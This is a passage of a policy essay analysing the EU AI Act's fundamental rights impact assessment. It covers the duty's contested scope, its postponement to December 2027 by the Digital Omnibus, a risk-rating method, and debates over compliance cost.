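Benifei's political group, the S&D, announced a broader duty than the one agreed. In its press release on the December deal, *S&Ds lead the way to world's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence*, the group claimed a "crucial role" in securing the FRIA and said that "companies using high-risk AI systems" would have to carry one out. That describes Parliament's version of June 2023. Under the deal, most companies had no such duty, and the release did not mention the public bodies that did.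 Lawyers had yet to finish the text, but the narrower scope was already in the presidency's November draft.

The group made this claim, not Benifei. He is quoted in the same release on powerful AI models and the workplace, and in Parliament's release on keeping rights and freedoms at the centre of the technology's development, but neither quotation mentions the FRIA.

Benifei's 2025 article came much closer to the law but still overstated its scope. He described a duty for the public sector and for sectors "such as banking". A bank needs a FRIA to score a person's credit, but normally not to hire staff. The only other sector named in the article is insurance, where the duty covers only life and health insurance. Benifei was right that the duty applies to law enforcement authorities. He presented the assessment as something Parliament had obtained and did not mention what Parliament had given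 up.

Commentators made similar mistakes. Social Europe's *The AI Act deregulation in disguise* groups banks with hospitals and schools as providers of services of general interest, which would suggest that a bank must assess all its high-risk AI. It also attributes the duty to pressure from civil society. That pressure mattered, but Parliament had adopted a FRIA months before the deal, and according to the presidency's notes, Parliament's insistence was the reason to accept one.

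### Was the duty hollowed out?

Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) welcomes the FRIA but objects that the trilogues let "the overwhelming majority of private actors off the hook", removed the involvement of affected people, and required measures only once a risk had materialised.

The first two criticisms are clearly correct. The third depends on how element (f) is read. Gill-Pedro reads the article as requiring deployers to specify measures for mitigating risk, which could include prevention. But the wording favours the critics, since it concerns what a deployer will do "in the case of the materialisation" of the risks. Article 26 partly compensates for these weaknesses. A deployer must suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to fundamental rights, and an assessment could give it that reason. However,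 this requirement is part of a duty to monitor systems in operation, and it is unclear how it would apply to a system that is not yet in use.

Supporters of a narrower duty can point to the burden of compliance. According to Wolters Kluwer's post, many organisations may be unable to understand a high-risk system's risks, let alone judge them against a whole catalogue of rights, and critics feared the burden would scare companies away from using AI in Europe. A small firm made to do an assessment it does not understand will probably copy one. This is a good argument for exempting small firms or giving them a simple template, but a poor one for exempting a retailer with 8,000 employees while binding a small municipality.

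Gill-Pedro offers a more principled reason, that human rights duties fall primarily on states. This fits Benifei's view that public bodies owe more care, and it explains why they come first in Article 27. Gill-Pedro gives a different reason for including banks and insurers, that a wrong decision on credit or insurance can significantly affect someone's life. But so can a wrong decision about a job, and he lists hiring among the uses that make predictions or evaluations that affect people. Neither reason explains why the law covers lenders but not employers. The most likely explanation is that Parliament won the inclusion of credit and insurance in the last days of bargaining and could not win more.

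Gill-Pedro also argues that the short list of elements matters less than it seems, because Article 27 is only a minimum. The Act fully harmonises the duties of providers, so member states can add very little to them. Public authorities, however, may do a more thorough FRIA than the article requires, do one where it requires none, or decide not to use a system. He compares these decisions to rules on how shops sell goods, which the EU's Court of Justice placed outside the law on free movement in 1993, and concludes that a provider could not challenge the decisions under EU law. If he is right, a city could regain most of what Parliament lost by consulting residents for six weeks and refusing any system without a convincing mitigation plan. But the city would have to choose to do so, and its choice would not help someone whom a private employer's software has rejected for a job.

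## Preparing to apply Article 27: methods, costs and the delay to December 2027

Article 27 has been law since August 2024, but few deployers have to follow it yet. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. On 8 July 2026, Parliament and the Council signed an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III.

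### How the date moved

The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025. It blamed slow implementation by member states and said companies needed time to adapt to complex rules, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, reports that member states were late in naming their supervisory authorities and that technical standards and compliance tools for high-risk systems were also late.

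Two parliamentary committees backed the postponement in March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Fazlioglu notes in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun.

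The official reasons for the delay apply more to providers than to deployers. Standards give providers a technical route to compliance, but a bank can describe whom its software will affect without them. The FRIA does depend on an authority that can receive the results, and on information that providers must supply only once their own duties apply. The law postponed all the high-risk duties together, and its recitals contain no separate reason for including the FRIA.

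Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Benifei's group, the S&D, voted 114 to 4 in favour, with 11 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. These totals do not show how Benifei voted, and they are a poor measure of support for the delay because the same law banned AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent.

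Benifei's article in The European Files appeared ten months before the Commission's proposal, so it doesn't show what he thought of the proposal. He argued in the article that trust encourages people to adopt AI. Someone who holds that view might oppose any delay, or might prefer to wait until deployers had the guidance to do the assessments properly.

### Systems already on the market

Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The rule covers "operators", which includes deployers as well as providers. According to Recital 39, the relevant date for a system is when the first unit of its type and model went on sale or into service.

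If a software firm starts selling a credit-scoring product in October 2027 and a bank buys the unchanged product in 2029, Article 111, read literally, exempts the bank from doing a FRIA, even though the bank has never used the software before and nobody has examined the effects on its customers. A narrower reading can be argued for, because the recital presents the rule as a way to give providers enough time and Article 27 concerns the deployer's own first use. But the wording of Article 111 favours the bank. The exemption may depend largely on whether retraining the software on newer data counts as a significant change in its design.

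Providers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, whether or not the design changes. A welfare office that starts using fraud software in the summer of 2027 could therefore run it for about three years before the Act requires an assessment. The 2024 Act already contained the 2030 deadline, but the postponement gives suppliers another sixteen months to launch products that will count as older systems.

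Where national law permits the police to use real-time facial recognition in public places, they already need a FRIA to do so. Article 5, which sets this condition, has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone the condition. Article 27, which describes the assessment, does not generally apply until December 2027.

### What else the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus did not change the list of deployers or the six elements of the assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the version in the Official Journal, replaces only paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 27. Any parts of its DPIA that a deployer reuses go "in the fundamental rights impact assessment", so the FRIA remains a separate document.

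Paragraph 5 requires the AI Office to develop a template, but it is unconfirmed whether the office had published one by December 2026. The Omnibus wording, "shall develop", does not settle the question because the 2024 Act used the same words. Neither law sets a deadline for the template. Under Recital 40, the Commission should have support measures ready in due time, but the duty will start on 2 December 2027 even if the template is late. A bank could then write its assessment but could not notify the authority as Article 27 prescribes, because it must submit the completed template.

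The legislators also left Article 27 out of other amendments to the Act. The Commission must now issue guidelines on Article 26, which covers deployers' general duties, but guidelines on Article 27 remain optional. The legislators added certain duties to share information with other companies to the list of provisions that carry the Act's own fines. They did not add the FRIA, so penalties for skipping it still depend on national law.

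The new Article 4a could improve the assessments by letting deployers use specially protected personal data to detect and correct bias. The 2024 Act gave providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for doing this, and Article 4a extends it to deployers. A bank, for example, may need data on ethnic origin, which EU law protects especially strictly, to find out whether its software refuses applicants of a particular ethnic origin more often than others who repay equally well. It may use the data only if the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The article does not require anyone to run such a test.

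The Omnibus also relaxed the duty to train staff. Deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any specific level. This reduces the pressure on a municipality to acquire the expertise it needs to assess how a benefits system might discriminate, though the change may be sensible for a shop that uses a chatbot.

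Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights must now go through the market surveillance authority when they use the Act to request a deployer's documents. The market surveillance authority must respond without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain the documents from the deployer. This extra step may matter little for the results of a FRIA, which the market surveillance authority should already hold, but it matters more for the test data and internal papers that support those results. Equality bodies and the other rights authorities can still ask a deployer directly where other laws allow it.

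### How to rate the risk to each right

Article 27 lists what an assessment must contain but does not explain how to judge whether a risk is serious. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method. Mantelero prepared the note for the Commission's research department, with support from Mihalis Kritikos, who works there. It is for researchers who seek funding from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and for the experts who review the ethics of their projects.

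The note "does not constitute official EU guidance", and no bank or public authority has to follow it. Mantelero describes the method as aligned with the AI Act. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, points out that the note relies on websites consulted between January and May 2024 and does not mention the Omnibus. Its account of the law is therefore more out of date than its method, since the Omnibus did not change what a deployer must assess.

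The assessor starts by planning and scoping the assessment and identifying risks. This includes establishing what the system does, whom it affects and which rights are at stake, often including rights other than privacy. A biased system for personalised medicine may harm the right to health as well as the right to non-discrimination. A companion robot in a school may raise questions about freedom of thought because it can pass on values to children. An annex gives examples for 35 articles of the EU Charter and lists credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance among the uses that may affect consumer protection.

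The assessor then rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, based on likelihood and severity. Likelihood depends on how probable the harm is and how many people it could reach, while severity depends on how bad the harm would be and how hard it would be to fix. A mistaken refusal that a loan officer corrects the next day is less severe than one that causes an applicant to lose a home, even if the software makes both mistakes equally often.

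The method does not turn these ratings into numbers or average them across rights. To see why, suppose a bank assesses its loan software and finds one serious problem: the software regularly refuses recent immigrants who would have repaid. The last column shows the result if the bank scored the four levels from 1 to 4.

| Right | Rating | Score if the bank used numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of personal data | Low | 1 |
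| Respect for private life | Low | 1 |
| Consumer protection | Low | 1 |
| Access to a court | Low | 1 |
| Non-discrimination | Very high | 4 |

The average is 8 divided by 5, or 1.6, which lies between low and medium. A manager who saw only that figure would probably approve the software. The bank could make the result look even better by adding five rights that the software hardly affects. The total would then be 13 over ten rights, an average of 1.3, even though the software would affect the immigrants just as much.

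An average can also understate improvements. If the bank had a loan officer review every refusal based on a short credit history, the risk of discrimination might fall from very high to medium. The average over the original five rights would drop only from 1.6 to 1.2, so a valuable safeguard would seem barely worth its cost.

Averaging the four levels treats the steps between them as equal. The levels are in order, but nothing shows that the step from low to medium equals the step from high to very high. Averaging also lets good protection of one person's data offset discrimination against someone else, which human rights law does not normally permit.

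Even with separate ratings, harm to a small minority may be rated lower than it deserves, because the number of people affected counts towards likelihood. If recent immigrants make up 2% of the bank's applicants, discrimination against them affects few applicants overall but may affect a large share of that group. The bank can avoid this problem by rating the risk to the group on its own, which fits Article 27's requirement to identify the categories of people affected.

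The ratings remain matters of judgement. Two careful assessors could disagree on whether a risk is high or very high, and a deployer eager to start could choose the lower level. The method requires the deployer to state that choice for each right, so a supervisor can ask for the reasons. The note also has a section on participation, which Article 27 leaves optional but could bring in people with less interest in a favourable answer.

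A deployer would have to adapt the method. A bank, for example, usually buys a finished product and can change only how the product is used, whereas researchers can often still change their system's design. The ratings help most with the parts of Article 27 that deal with affected people and specific risks, and less with oversight and complaints.

### Is the assessment worth its cost?

Complaints about cost helped produce the Omnibus. Its recitals describe the compliance burden as "heavier than expected" and attribute this to late standards and late national arrangements. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the proposed delay but called for "bolder" action, according to Euronews. In the quoted statement, it requested further changes concerning large AI models and copyright, not the FRIA.

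Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues more broadly that the Act overregulates and sets excessive requirements for high-risk systems, and calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". That description is largely right for Article 27. A bank that does a FRIA in 2028 will have to cover the same six elements as it would have in 2026. The Omnibus simplified documentation and quality management for smaller providers, but it did not exempt small deployers from the FRIA.

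The recitals do not estimate what a FRIA costs, so it is hard to tell how much the new cross-references will save. The savings will be largest where the DPIA is already thorough, for example in describing the software, the data and the applicants. They will be small for discrimination or consumer protection if DPIAs tend to neglect them, as Mantelero still maintains in the 2026 note. If so, much of the remaining cost comes from work that organisations should have been doing anyway, and that cost is weak evidence of duplication.

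Critics on the other side think the Omnibus conceded too much. Diego Naranjo, writing for the rights organisation Liberties after the June vote, called it a worrying step towards weakening a decade of digital rights protections. In November 2025, a critic quoted by Euronews warned that biased AI could deny someone a loan without their knowledge or consent. The warning describes the harm fairly, but the delay does not make such discrimination legal, because equality and data protection law still apply. Until December 2027, however, the AI Act imposes no general duty to check for the problem before using the software. This matters because an applicant who does not know why a bank refused a loan is unlikely to sue.

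Benifei answers the charge that the Act obstructs innovation by arguing that it builds trust. That argument defends the Act as a whole, but it cannot show whether a particular form is worth the staff time it takes. A more direct answer is that an early assessment can prevent later expense. If a bank finds that software is unfair to immigrants before signing a contract, it can ask for a different model or choose another supplier. If it finds out two years later, it may have to replace the software, reopen thousands of decisions and defend itself in court.

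This argument works only if the assessment finds the problem and the bank acts on it. A form copied from a privacy assessment would cost less to complete but would probably leave the bank with the same legal bill. The saving is also uncertain for any one deployer, because many systems will never lead to a lawsuit. The cost is easiest to justify where a system makes many similar decisions about people who cannot easily challenge them, since one undetected fault can harm thousands.
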